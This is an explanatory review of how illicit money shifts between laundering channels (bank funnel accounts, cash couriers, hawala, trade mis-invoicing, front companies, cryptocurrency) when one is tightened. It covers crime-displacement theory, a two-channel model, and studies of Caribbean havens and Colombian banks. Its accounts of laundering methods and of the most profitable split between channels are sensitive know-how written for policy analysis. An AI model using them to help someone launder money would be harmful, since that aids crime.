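# Displacement of illicit finance between channels when one channel is tightened

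## The channels illicit money uses and the controls placed on them

Illicit finance includes money earned from crime, money raised to pay for crime (such as a terrorist attack), and money hidden from tax or sanctions authorities. A channel is a way of moving, storing or disguising this money, such as a bank transfer, a cash courier, a false invoice or a cryptocurrency. When governments make one channel harder to use, some of the money may move to another, which is called displacement. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering (AML) standards, has warned of displacement since at least 2006.

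The displacement share is the fraction of the blocked flow that reappears in other channels. It runs from 0, where all of it stops, to 1, where all of it moves. People who switch also bear a substitution cost in fees, delay, theft, risk of detection or limits on volume, so a control may hurt them even when the share is close to 1.

### The main channels

Bank and wire transfers can move very large sums across borders, and they leave a record at every bank on the way. Launderers who need to bank cash often use a funnel account. Several people deposit cash into the account in different cities, and someone else withdraws it. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes the case of a former TD Bank employee in Florida, whom prosecutors charged in December 2024. He allegedly took bribes to issue dozens of debit cards on accounts in the names of shell companies,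 which exist mainly on paper. A laundering network then allegedly used the cards to withdraw millions of dollars of drug money from cash machines in Colombia.

Cash couriers avoid bank records. In 2024 four flight attendants pleaded guilty to taking bulk cash from a laundering organisation, carrying it past airport security through the lane for known crew, and handing it to accomplices in the Dominican Republic. According to the complaint, the total was about $8 million. According to the UK government's *National Risk Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing 2025*, crime in the UK probably generates more than £12 billion in cash a year, of which smugglers take an estimated £2 billion out of the country.

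Hawala is a transfer through brokers who pay out at the other end and settle with each other later, so money need not cross a border for each payment. Jost and Sandhu give an example in *The Hawala Alternative Remittance System and its Role in Money Laundering*, a primer for the US Treasury and Interpol. A taxi driver in New York wants to send $5,000 to his brother in Karachi. He gives the cash to Yasmeen, who runs a music shop and travel agency. She offers 37 rupees to the dollar, less a fee of one rupee per dollar, so the brother will get 180,000 rupees, about 26,000 more than through a bank. Yasmeen contacts Ghulam, a broker in Karachi, who has the rupees delivered to the brother, usually within a day.

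Yasmeen now holds $5,000 that she owes to Ghulam. She can clear the debt by shipping him telephone equipment worth $20,000 and billing him for only $15,000. A payment in the other direction would also clear it, which El-Qorchi (2002) calls reverse hawala in *Hawala*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Suppose a mother in Karachi has to pay $5,000 for her son's studies in New York. She gives rupees to Ghulam, Yasmeen gives the son dollars, and the brokers' debt is cleared without a shipment. FATF's *The role of Hawala and other similar service providers in money laundering* distinguishes hawala from other money transmission by its settlement outside the banks, through trade, cash or netting over a long period.

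Many of the customers are migrants sending wages home. Criminals use similar brokers, and FATF (2026) found that more than 80% of reporting jurisdictions counted underground banking and hawala among the main channels of professional launderers. That figure counts jurisdictions and does not measure how much money is moved. A similar Chinese system has grown especially fast. Chinese residents may send only $50,000 abroad a year, so brokers sell them dollars from American drug sales and take payment in renminbi inside China. The cartel receives its money in Mexico almost at once. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, a law firm's summary of a US Treasury notice, the cartel thus avoids the risk of smuggling cash and Mexico's limits on dollar deposits. China's currency controls and Mexico's deposit limits therefore both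 send business to the same brokers.

Trade-based laundering moves value by misstating the price, quantity or nature of goods, as Yasmeen did with her invoice, or by buying goods with illicit money and exporting them. In April 2025 an American court sentenced three men for their part in a scheme of the second kind. Cells in the United States used fraudulently obtained gift cards to buy electronics, mostly Apple products, and collected them in warehouses for shipment to China, Hong Kong and South-East Asia.

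A front company is a registered business whose owners mix illicit money with real or invented revenue. One Florida man, whose businesses included a grocery store and a restaurant, told undercover agents that he would deposit about $5,000 of their cash a day and that they might need invoices to explain it. He went to prison in 2025. The UK government reports that corrupt officials' money often passes through offshore companies and trusts into real estate, which can hold its value for years.

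Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a public ledger, the blockchain, which shows the addresses involved but not their owners' names. Criminals increasingly choose stablecoins, which are tied to a national currency, usually the dollar, and whose issuers can often freeze balances. Some use a mixer, a service that pools many users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. Most eventually need to cash out, which means exchanging their cryptocurrency for money or goods they can use. In one American case, prosecutors allege that couriers collected drug cash around the country and swapped it for cryptocurrency with black-market dealers, and that accomplices turned the cryptocurrency back into cash for cartel leaders in Mexico and Colombia. The US Treasury says cryptocurrency is still used for laundering far less than ordinary money is.

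### Moving value, storing it and making it look lawful

Textbooks divide laundering into placement (getting dirty money into the financial system), layering (obscuring its origin with further transactions) and integration (bringing it back as apparently lawful income). This model fits a drug dealer's cash well but many other cases poorly. For studying displacement, it is more useful to ask which functions a channel serves for its user, because someone who loses a channel has to replace only those functions. A channel may move value, store it or make it look lawful. A hawala transfer moves money well but gives the recipient no explanation of where it came from. Gold stores value. A busy car wash makes illicit cash look like ordinary takings.

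Terrorists often do not need to make money look lawful. Lone attackers and small cells need very little, and much of it comes from wages, benefits or family, as FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) describes. Larger groups have to get funds into places with few banks, and in conflict zones they rely heavily on cash and hawala. Drug traffickers are in a worse position because they hold large amounts of cash, often in the wrong country, and want both to pay suppliers abroad and to spend the profit without questions about its source.

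A sanctioned state may earn its money openly from exports, but banks and suppliers will refuse a deal if they see who is behind it, so it looks for channels that move value under somebody else's name. Pillay (2026), in *Fighting illicit financial flows*, a review of research by the anti-corruption programme GI ACE, describes how traders in the Western Balkans imported European goods with civilian and military uses after 2022 and sent them on to Russia, helped by smuggling routes and false invoices. Tax evaders usually earn their income lawfully but don't declare it. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, note that estimates of laundering typically leave out tax evasion because the income is usually lawful. A dentist with undeclared fees wants somewhere to keep them unnoticed and has little use for a courier network.

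### The controls

Most controls work through private firms. Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks and many other businesses must identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. American banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, and a traveller who takes more than that across the border must declare it. Splitting a deposit to stay under the reporting threshold is an offence.

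FATF, which the G7 countries established in 1989, writes the standards behind most national rules. Its assessors and those of its regional partners grade each country's compliance with every recommendation on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. FATF also publishes lists of countries with weak systems. The Government of Bermuda's *AML/ATF Ministerial Advisory 2/2026* (2026), for instance, passed on the lists of 19 June 2026 to local firms, which must check customers from higher-risk countries more strictly. A country can get good grades for its written rules and still enforce them poorly. In its fourth round of assessments, FATF found that 69% of jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing.

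The standards have spread to both newer and older channels. FATF extended them to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019, with identity checks for transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros (Nershi 2025, *How strong are international standards in practice?*). Many countries require hawala brokers to register or obtain a licence, and some ban them. El-Qorchi warned in 2002 that coercive regulation could push lawful brokers further underground.

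Governments use sanctions to freeze the assets of named people, companies or states and forbid others to deal with them. By April 2025, British financial sanctions covered more than 3,600 individuals and 990 entities. A geographic targeting order is narrower. The US Treasury uses it to make named businesses in a given area temporarily report more transactions than usual. Authorities may also close a cryptocurrency exchange or mixer, commonly by seizing its servers. These measures differ greatly in how much room they leave for switching. Users of a closed exchange can move to a rival, but a freeze on a named person applies at every bank that checks the list.

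In de-risking, a bank closes whole classes of accounts without any such order, such as those of money transmitters, because serving them costs too much or seems too risky. Lawful customers lose their accounts with the rest. Closing even a single suspicious account can backfire. The US Treasury reports that some couriers for Chinese laundering networks rush to deposit as much illicit cash as they can when a bank warns them that it will close their account. The bank then closes the account and sends them the balance as a cheque.

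### Whether controls stop money or move it

FATF took a pessimistic view in 2006, writing that when governments act against certain methods of laundering, "criminal activities tend to migrate to other methods." Colella and colleagues use this line as the epigraph to their paper. FATF holds much the same view today, writing that as countries apply its standards, criminals must keep exploring new ways to raise and move funds.

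Others hold that controls deter crime, or at least make it less profitable, even when some money moves to other channels. In December 2020, FATF's president, Marcus Pleyer, said that countries could make laundering through trade "too risky, too complicated and, in the end, unprofitable" (AML Intelligence, 2020). The two positions are partly compatible, since a criminal can switch channels and still be worse off. They differ on how good the next-best channel is. Nershi argues that it is poor for cryptocurrency, because exchanges in unregulated countries generally lack the banking links to change large volumes into ordinary money, and traders on the dark web must arrange each deal by hand with nobody to guarantee it.

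Pillay's review gives the pessimists some support. It finds limited evidence that three decades of reform have reduced illicit flows. It also describes sanctioned networks shifting from London towards Dubai and Hong Kong, while networks linked to corruption stayed largely in Western financial centres and the offshore territories those centres control. Both kinds of network faced the same general tightening, so this difference is hard to reconcile with any single displacement share.

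Tightening one channel may also reduce illicit activity in places or methods that the authorities did not target, an effect called diffusion of benefits. For example, launderers who do not know which banks have adopted a new check might avoid all banks.

### Why displacement is hard to measure

To calculate a displacement share, one needs the amount a control blocked and the amount that reappeared in other channels, but nobody observes either. The best-known estimate of total illicit money, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, runs from 2.3% to 5.5% of world output. The effect of a rule that removed a tenth of all laundering would be too small to detect within that range. Nershi argues that national estimates rest on assumptions no one can verify. El-Qorchi thought reliable figures for hawala were impossible because outsiders can hardly ever see the brokers' records.

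The amount of cash seized depends on both the flow and the fraction of it that officers intercept. Suppose customs officers catch 5% of a £2 billion flow of smuggled cash, or £100 million, and the next year seize £50 million. The flow may have halved, or officers may have caught only 2.5% of an unchanged flow because they were short of staff or the cash was better hidden. Even if the flow did halve, the seizure figures don't show whether the other £1 billion stopped moving or went through a hawala broker instead. The UK government says that officers seize cash entering the country much less often than cash leaving it, and that this probably reflects a smaller inward flow. However, searching outbound travellers more often than inbound ones would produce the same pattern.

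Bank reports are a similarly weak measure of laundering. American institutions filed more than 137,000 reports on suspected Chinese laundering networks from 2020 to 2024, covering $312 billion. But American banks often report on a first impression, as Nershi points out, while Swiss banks do so only after a thorough inquiry. A rise in reports can therefore mean that laundering has increased or only that banks have become more cautious.

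Channels also overlap. Yasmeen may bank her customer's cash as shop takings and settle with Ghulam by a false invoice, so that one sum of $5,000 passes through hawala, a business account and foreign trade. Adding up the channels would count it three times. Growth in a new channel also doesn't prove that money left an old one. The UK government finds limited evidence that cryptocurrency has displaced other laundering methods, and no indication that criminals are moving away from cash. Criminals seem mostly to have added cryptocurrency to the methods they already used.

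Researchers have found several ways to partly fill these gaps. Some use formal economic models to work out when a launderer would switch channels and when he would give up. Others use business registers, bank records or trade data to compare places that a new rule affected strongly with places it barely affected, or follow one country's records before and after a crackdown. Public blockchains show the payments themselves, though researchers often have to guess who controls the addresses. Some researchers pose as customers, ask firms for anonymous companies or accounts, and count how many agree. Case reports trace particular groups from channel to channel, but mainly groups that were caught. Researchers also survey users about what they do. Prices are a more indirect measure. If launderers charge more after a control comes in, their customers are paying for it, even if the amount of money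 that has moved is unknown.

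## Models of when money moves and when it stops

### Displacement of ordinary crime

Criminologists have argued about displacement since at least the 1970s, mostly in studies of burglary, theft and robbery. In 1976 Thomas Reppetto listed five ways an offender might respond when his usual crime is blocked: he can offend at another time, in another place, against another target or by another method, or he can take up a different crime. In *Displacement*, a review of 55 studies, Hesseling points out that an offender can combine these. A burglar might change neighbourhood, tactics and hours at once. A trafficker who switches from a bank to a courier has changed his method, which criminologists call tactical displacement.

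Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, argued that an offender will switch to a new crime only where it suits his abilities and needs, because crimes differ in the skill they require, the risk they carry and what they pay. Swedish experience with cheque fraud fits this. From 1971 anyone paying by cheque had to show identification. Forgeries fell, and researchers found no rise in the other crimes that forgers might have taken up.

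How much displacement occurs depends much on how good the substitute is, as two British measures in Hesseling's review show. From January 1971 every new car sold in England had to have a steering lock. The proportion of new cars stolen fell by two-thirds, but the risk to older cars without locks almost doubled. Thieves still had plenty of cars they already knew how to steal. In the 1980s the Post Office put security screens between cashiers and customers in 1,300 London branches, and robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Some robbers switched to pointing guns at the screen, but this worked badly and more attempts failed.

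*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform the offender. Across 574 checks for side effects, the evaluations found displacement in 26% and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell outside the measure's target, in 27%. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the two, less crime was displaced to other places than was prevented, on average.

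These percentages measure how often evaluations found displacement, not how much crime moved. An evaluation would count once whether 5% or 90% of the burglaries moved next door. The standard of proof was also low. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which explains the coding, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Only 49 of the checks looked for a change of method, the kind of switch that matters most for money. Of these, 11 (22%) found displacement and six found diffusion.

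Evaluators can also miss displacement completely if offenders move somewhere that keeps no comparable records, or take up a crime that victims rarely report. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a later review of 43 quasi-experimental studies, found that displacement was uncommon even when measures were applied to larger areas. This answers the common suspicion that researchers look only at the streets next to the target and overlook offenders who travel further, but it can't rule out displacement into crimes that nobody records, which include most laundering.

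### Measuring how much moves

The displacement share puts a number on the amount, counting only changes that the control caused:

displacement share = rise elsewhere ÷ fall in the tightened channel

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, gives the example of a project that prevents 100 crimes in its target area while 50 more occur in a comparison area. If displacement accounts for all 50, the displaced share is 0.5 and the project has still prevented a net 50 crimes.

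The condition about cause is difficult to establish. Hesseling describes a police campaign in Washington, DC, during which reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. If the campaign caused all of both changes, the displaced share was 0.45. The evaluators concluded that no crime had moved to the suburbs, which would make the share 0. The share depends on how suburban crime would have changed without the campaign, which these figures don't measure.

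The share of money displaced also doesn't measure harm. Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime does less damage than the old one, and malign when it does more. If a gang moves all its money from bank accounts to couriers, the share is 1 whether or not the public is better off. The gang may pay more and risk theft, but the police lose the bank records they could have used to find it.

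### Why money may move more easily than burglary

A drug trafficker whose bank closes his account can't call off the crime, as a burglar can when he finds his usual street full of police. The trafficker has already committed his crime, and he still has the cash and suppliers who expect payment. He can hide the money for a while, but he needs another channel unless he is willing to keep it hidden for good.

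Distance and lack of skill also limit a burglar more than a launderer. Offenders tend to stay close to places and methods they know, and the chance of displacement falls as the alternatives become less familiar. A burglar has to learn a new district himself, whereas a trafficker with money to launder can pay a professional who already has the shell companies or the contacts abroad. The trafficker can also buy the same things with $100,000 from a hawala broker as with $100,000 from a bank, so in Cornish and Clarke's terms the channels meet much the same need.

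Displacement also depends on the kind of offender. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for alternatives than casual offenders. Hesseling notes that several researchers found drug dealing extremely prone to displacement. When Amsterdam police put pressure on two streets, the dealers warned each other by radio about undercover officers, changed their hours and corners, and used disguises and foreign languages. Like most large launderers, these dealers had a business to keep going.

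The 26% figure from studies of situational prevention probably understates displacement in organised laundering, by an unknown amount. It may be a better guide for small users. A dentist who hides some fees because his bank makes it easy has no broker and may not want one. If the bank tightens its checks, he may give up, as a casual shoplifter does when the local supermarket improves its security.

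### A model with two channels

Colella and colleagues modeled a criminal's choice between offshore accounts and front companies to guide their study of American counties. They found that the number of businesses in those counties increased after Caribbean havens tightened their rules.

The criminal has E dollars of dirty money. He puts z dollars into front companies and sends the rest, E − z, offshore. Each dollar sent offshore comes back as *a* clean dollars, where *a* is less than 1, and the remainder pays for hiding its origin. Colella and colleagues use 75 cents as an illustration, and cite an estimate that financial firms charge launderers up to 8% of the proceeds. Stricter rules lower *a*. The rate stays the same however much he sends, so the offshore channel has no capacity limit.

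With front companies, the criminal instead uses dirty money to set up or buy ordinary businesses and pay their workers, and the businesses sell real goods. Competition keeps their profits at zero, so he gets back in clean takings what he put in. He loses money only if the authorities detect the fronts, which becomes more likely as the number of fronts grows. The model assumes that the authorities confiscate a fraction of the fronts equal to their share of all local businesses, so if one local business in 20 is a front, he loses one front in 20.

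Let K be the cost of owning every business in the area. The fronts' share of local business is then z/K, and K measures the capacity of the front-company channel. If the number and size of firms stay fixed, the criminal ends up with

clean money = a(E − z) + z(1 − z/K)

The first dollar he puts into a front company comes back almost whole. Each further dollar brings back less, because it also makes his existing fronts easier to spot. Counting that effect, an extra dollar yields 1 − 2z/K. He should keep adding fronts until this falls to *a*, the yield offshore, which happens at

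z = K(1 − a)/2

or at z = E if he runs out of money first.

Holding K fixed simplifies the original model, in which the number of firms adjusts. In that model, front companies pay wages, workers spend them locally, and the business sector grows, although some honest firms may lose out to the fronts. The original equations imply that K would rise by about 9% if *a* fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so keeping K fixed slightly understates how much the criminal moves.

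### Two cases with the same displacement share

Suppose the criminal has $100,000 (E = 100, in thousands of dollars) and new rules cut the offshore yield from 0.90 to 0.75. He might live in a place with few businesses to hide among (K = 400) or in one with four times as many (K = 1,600).

| Capacity (K) | Offshore yield (a) | In front companies (z) | Offshore | Clean money | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
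| 400 | 0.90 | 20 | 80 | 91 | 9 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 50 | 50 | 81.25 | 18.75 |
| 1,600 | 0.90 | 80 | 20 | 94 | 6 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 100 | 0 | 93.75 | 6.25 |

In the smaller place, 30 leaves the offshore accounts, and all of it moves to front companies. In the larger place, 20 does the same. The displacement share is therefore 1 in both, but the criminal's loss more than doubles in the smaller place and hardly changes in the larger. Anyone who looked only at where the money went would judge the rule a complete failure in both places, and would be wrong about the smaller one.

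The substitution cost is higher in the smaller place. The 30 that he moved used to lose 10 cents on the dollar offshore. Moving it adds 5.25 to his losses on front companies, or 17.5 cents on the dollar, so the substitution cost is 7.5 cents per dollar moved. In the larger place it is only 1.25 cents. In the smaller place, the rule also increases his losses on the money he doesn't move, because the 50 still offshore now loses 25 cents on the dollar instead of 10.

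Switching still pays in both places. If he had left his money where it was, he would have ended with 79 in the smaller place and 91 in the larger. By moving it, he recovers about a fifth of what the rule would have cost him in the smaller place and more than nine-tenths in the larger.

Capacity also limits what further tightening can achieve. When the offshore yield falls to 1 − 2E/K, which is 0.875 in the larger place and 0.50 in the smaller, all his money is in front companies. Further tightening offshore then has no effect on him. Even if the authorities closed the offshore channel completely, he would lose only 6.25 of his 100 in the larger place and 25 in the smaller.

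If capacity is smaller still, some of the money stops. In a village where K is 100 and the offshore yield is 0.90, the criminal keeps 5 in front companies and 95 offshore. If the offshore channel closes, he raises the amount in front companies to 50. He stops there because he owns half the businesses in the village, and he would lose more to confiscation than he gained by adding more. The other 50 stays dirty. Of the 95 that the closure blocked, 45 has moved, so the displacement share is about 0.47.

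Other channels have limited capacity too. A hawala broker can settle cheaply only as long as other customers want to send money the other way. Chinese brokers who buy drug dollars are limited by how many dollars Chinese residents want beyond their legal allowance. A courier network is limited by how many people will carry cash and how much each can take before customs officers notice.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

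**Deterrence.** The model keeps E fixed, so the criminal earns as much dirty money after the rule as before, and any money that leaves one channel has to enter the other. The displacement share is therefore 1 as long as he uses both channels. The model also rules out diffusion of benefits, in which both channels shrink, although Guerette and Bowers found diffusion about as often as displacement.

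Suppose instead that the higher cost of laundering makes some deals not worth doing, and E falls from 100 to 90 in the smaller place. The best amount to keep in front companies is still 50, because E does not enter the formula for z. The whole reduction of 10 therefore comes out of the offshore accounts, which fall from 80 to 40 rather than to 50. Front companies gain 30 of the 40 that left, so the share is 0.75. In the larger place, a criminal who still keeps 93.75 of every 100 has little reason to cut back. The assumption that E is fixed is therefore most doubtful where capacity is small.

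Colella and colleagues defend it by noting that spending on some illegal goods, such as drugs, does not seem to have responded to recent anti-money-laundering rules. An earlier version of the study, *Hiding Filthy Lucre in Plain Sight* by Maskus, Peri and Rubinchik (2021), adds that opium production in 2017 was the highest since monitoring began in 2000. That is weak evidence, because production might have grown even more without the rules. *No Country for Dirty Money*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, provides a better test, which relies on FATF having assessed countries at different times. They found that an assessment raised the detection of laundering cases by 37% but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Because traffickers hide their business, the study could have missed a modest fall in trafficking, but probably not a large one.

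Tax evaders, by contrast, can stop hiding money without giving up their income. If the dentist would owe 20% tax on his fees, hiding them offshore is worthwhile at a cost of 10% but not at 25%. At 25% he will declare the money, and if he was using no other channel, his displacement share is 0.

The criminal in the model knows both channels and can use either. One who knows only the offshore channel will send all his money through it while it works. When the yield falls from 0.90 to 0.75, he gets 75 in clean money from every 100 he sends instead of 90, but he moves nothing to the other channel, so the rule acts on him like a tax. If the authorities close the offshore channel, he has no way to launder his money.

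He could also pay a broker to run the front companies. Suppose the broker charges 5 cents on the dollar and K is 400. Tightening then raises the amount in front companies from 10 to 40, so 30 moves, the same as without a broker, but he ends with 79 clean instead of 81.25. A market in laundering services can keep the displacement share high among people with no skill of their own, but the broker takes a good part of the benefit of switching.

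Another explanation of diffusion is that people think a control reaches further than it does. In April 1965 New York increased its subway police from 1,219 to more than 3,100 and put officers on every train and in every station from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply by day as well as by night, although researchers had expected robbers to switch to the daytime. The effect wore off after about eight months. Launderers who avoid all banks after some adopt a new check might likewise return once somebody tries a bank that has not adopted it.

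**Speed.** In the model, the criminal can also switch channels at once, but a real one first has to find premises, register companies and recruit people he can trust. Colella and colleagues observe that offshore links kept falling for years after the Caribbean reforms, and suggest that people needed time to wind up their business abroad.

Suppose the criminal launders 100 a year and needs a year to switch. In the smaller place he gets 79 in the first year and 81.25 a year after that, so most of his loss is permanent and the delay adds little to it. In the larger place he gets 91 in the first year and 93.75 a year after that, against 94 before the rule. Nearly all the harm to him there comes in the first year, and an evaluator who measured the effect then would conclude that the rule had worked and no money had moved. To make laundering much more expensive for criminals with a good alternative,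 authorities would have to keep changing which channels they tighten.

The criminal may have more than two channels. Colella and colleagues leave the others out, assuming that their use does not affect the trade-off between offshore accounts and front companies. Suppose that a hawala broker in the smaller place will return 85 cents on the dollar, however much the criminal sends. While offshore accounts yield 90 cents, he does not use the broker. When they yield only 75 cents, he empties them, gives the broker 70 and raises the amount he puts through front companies from 20 to 30. He ends with 87.25 in clean money, 6 more than without the broker.

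All of the 80 that left the offshore accounts moved to other channels, so the true displacement share is 1. A researcher who could see business registers but not the broker's books would see offshore money fall by 80 and money in front companies grow by 10, and would estimate the share at 0.125.

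## Comparisons using business, bank and trade records

When Colella and colleagues tested their model on American counties, they were in roughly the position of a researcher who can see business registers but not a hawala broker's books. They and three other teams used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in places more and less exposed to tighter AML rules. Suppose the number of businesses grows by 3% in counties with many offshore ties and by 2.5% in similar counties with few. If the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the rules account for the extra half a percentage point.

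The comparison cancels out anything that affects every place equally, such as a change in national interest rates, but it also cancels out displacement that is equally strong everywhere. If drug dealers in every county had responded to the rules by opening front companies at the same rate, the number of businesses would have risen by the same percentage in both groups, and the comparison would not have detected the displacement.

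### Caribbean havens and American front companies

In 2008 the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, FATF's regional partner, began assessing most of the Caribbean havens and pressing them to tighten their rules. Colella and colleagues estimated when the rules actually changed by converting the assessors' grades on 49 recommendations into a yearly score for each of seven havens. The biggest change came in 2009, when Bermuda and the Cayman Islands began to enforce new rules. Those two accounted for 94% of the recorded links between the United States and the Caribbean havens.

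The records come from the Panama Papers and three other leaks, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published as databases. Each link in the records connects an American address to a company, trust or similar entity in one of the havens. The researchers ranked about 3,000 counties by the number of links created by 2004, long before the reforms. Manhattan had the most links, and many counties had none.

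The *Economic Journal* published the finished version of Colella, Maskus and Peri's *Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations* in April 2026. *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, RFBerlin's summary for policymakers, reports that after 2009 offshore links fell by about 3% and business establishments rose by about 0.6% in more exposed counties, relative to less exposed ones. Each location of a chain counts as a separate establishment. Before the reforms, neither trend had differed significantly between the two groups of counties.

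The researchers then looked for signs that the extra businesses were fronts. The new businesses hired fewer workers than usual and had unusually high revenue per worker, as one would expect if owners were recording fake sales. The increase was concentrated in small firms and in sectors that take a lot of cash. In CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations*, Peri, one of the three economists, explains that criminals prefer small firms because buying a company like Apple would soon attract attention, while a car wash is much less likely to be audited.

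The effect was also stronger where there was more drug money to launder. The White House drug policy office designates some counties as high-intensity drug trafficking areas. In the 2024 draft, the same increase in offshore exposure raised the number of businesses by about 0.57% in these counties and 0.26% elsewhere. Cash purchases of property also became more common in exposed counties. Drug money can buy a house without a mortgage, and reselling the house can make the money look lawful.

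The published national estimate is about 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion, up from about $7 billion in the 2024 draft. Both versions value a business at roughly $300,000, so they differ in the number of businesses. The published number is 0.6% of the roughly 7.9 million establishments in the United States. In the draft, however, 0.6% was the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, and the average county's exposure was only about half a standard deviation. The draft therefore estimated eight extra businesses in the average county, while the published total implies about 15. Both totals are imprecise because big cities have far more offshore links and far more businesses than the average county, so adding up the effect county by county could give a very different figure.

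According to Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025), $14 billion is about 10% of the annual American market for illegal drugs. The $14 billion is what the businesses would sell for, while the drug market is measured in yearly sales, so the comparison doesn't show that a tenth of drug money moved into front companies. A launderette worth $300,000 might take in $100,000 of drug money every year for a decade, or none at all.

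### Front companies or an uneven recovery

Business registers don't record whether an owner paid with drug money, so the researchers had to infer it from the kind of business and its location. Each of the signs they used has an innocent explanation. For example, a new florist with one employee may be a legitimate business. Peri himself describes the evidence as indirect.

Colella and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative because new fronts compete with honest firms and drive some of them out. In their model, the number of fronts therefore grows by at least as large a percentage as the number of all businesses. This argument helps only if other evidence establishes that there were fronts, because it can't show that the extra businesses were fronts.

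The reforms took effect during a severe recession, which makes this harder to settle. Offshore links were concentrated on the coasts and in financial centres, which may have recovered faster than the rest of the country after the 2008 crisis. People who had lost their jobs may have set up one-person businesses. Buyers who needed a mortgage may have been unable to get one, leaving more of the property market to cash buyers. An uneven recovery could thus have produced many of the same patterns without any laundering. The crisis could even explain some of the lost links, if people closed offshore companies they could no longer afford.

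To guard against this, the study compares counties within the same state and year. It also allows counties with different incomes and unemployment rates in 2004 to develop differently afterwards. But two counties with the same income in 2004 could still have had very different housing booms, or depended to different degrees on banking. The results by sector only partly ease this concern. In exposed counties, the share of cash-intensive and other high-risk businesses grew, while the share of money-service firms and non-bank lenders shrank. The study attributes the shrinkage to the tighter offshore rules, but a credit crisis would also close lenders.

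Two other checks somewhat support the study's conclusion. Links to havens outside the Caribbean group, such as the Cook Islands, predicted no such leakage, which would be odd if offshore links were merely a sign of rich counties that recovered quickly. But there were only about 4,200 of these links, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Investment by publicly listed companies didn't rise either, which suggests that changes in tax avoidance by big firms were not responsible. This doesn't rule out tax evasion by private owners, who could have closed a Bermuda company they used to hide income and put the money into a shop.

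The draft also reports that the effect in counties whose Caribbean links ran through China or Hong Kong was about four times that of other links. The researchers suggest that criminals in those counties had paid less to launder money through Asian networks and so had more to move. The counties may also simply have done more business with China, whose economy kept growing through the crisis.

The study gives fairly good evidence that business numbers grew faster in offshore-linked counties after 2009, and the pattern in drug-trafficking areas makes it plausible that front companies account for part of the difference. The evidence on how many front companies there were is much weaker.

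### Why no displacement share follows

Peri compares the result to squeezing a balloon, which implies a displacement share of 1 because all the squeezed air moves elsewhere. The study can't support that or any other figure, because it measures the tightened channel in links and the alternative in businesses.

The number of links is a poor measure of money. One link may belong to a trust that holds $50 million and another to a dormant company, and many are presumably lawful. In the draft's average county, which had about 12 links, the reforms removed about 1.6% of them, or roughly a fifth of one link, compared with eight new businesses. That is too few for all eight owners to have used the lost links. The leaked links are at best a small sample of a county's offshore business, and nobody knows how much dirty money passed through the rest.

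If $20 billion had left the Caribbean and criminals had put $14 billion of it into front companies, the share that reached front companies would be 0.7. If $140 billion had left, the same $14 billion would be a share of only 0.1, but the business registers would look the same. In that second case, the other $126 billion might have stopped moving or gone to channels that the study didn't cover, as in the model where a hawala broker took most of the money.

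### Drug money in Colombian banks

Bank deposits are measured in money, so they are a better guide to how much left the tightened channel. Colombia had done little to enforce its money laundering rules before 2008. In 2005 its financial intelligence unit received only 36 reports that could start an investigation. In 2008 the government required banks to set up a system to identify and manage the risk of criminals using them to launder money.

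Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, compared deposits in municipalities with different amounts of drug trafficking. They measured trafficking by how much cocaine authorities had seized in each place before the new rules. They used seizures rather than maps of coca fields because cocaine brings in about six times as much money as coca leaves. Seizures depend on where police look, so the ranking of municipalities is rough.

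For each standard deviation of additional trafficking, deposit growth was 1.2% lower after the rules came in, a reduction equal to 12.4% of its earlier average. The effect became noticeable only about 18 months later, when the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors rose sharply. This timing is evidence against the world financial crisis as the cause, since a fall caused by the crisis would have no particular reason to coincide with the rise in cases. It also suggests that the written rules did little until banks and their customers expected enforcement.

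The study therefore supports the view that controls can push dirty money out of banks, or at least keep more from coming in. However, some of the missing deposits may have belonged to lawful customers who lost their accounts through de-risking.

It is unknown where the traffickers' money went. They may have kept it as cash, bought land or cattle, left it abroad, or earned less of it. They may also have used banks elsewhere in Colombia, which would distort the comparison. If $1 million moves from banks in a trafficking town to banks in a quiet one, deposits fall by $1 million in the first and rise by $1 million in the second. The gap between the towns widens by $2 million, although no money has left the banking system. A researcher who used that change to measure the money driven out of banks would report $2 million instead of zero.

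The effects on borrowers give some reason to think that traffickers did not simply move their deposits to rival banks. Banks that relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending in places with little or no trafficking. For each standard deviation of exposure to those banks, small firms' sales fell by 9.3% more and their debts to lenders by 24.3% more than those of similar firms. The number of firms and employment growth also declined in the affected municipalities as a whole. If the deposits had simply moved to rival banks, those banks could have lent the money to many of the same firms, and the damage should have been smaller.

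The published version of *Drug money and bank lending* adds a test using satellite images of lights at night, which reflect both registered and unregistered economic activity. The researchers found that the losses did not come from activity moving between firms, or from registered businesses to unregistered ones. This result concerns the firms that lost credit. It does not show whether drug money went underground, because hidden cash does not produce light that satellites can detect.

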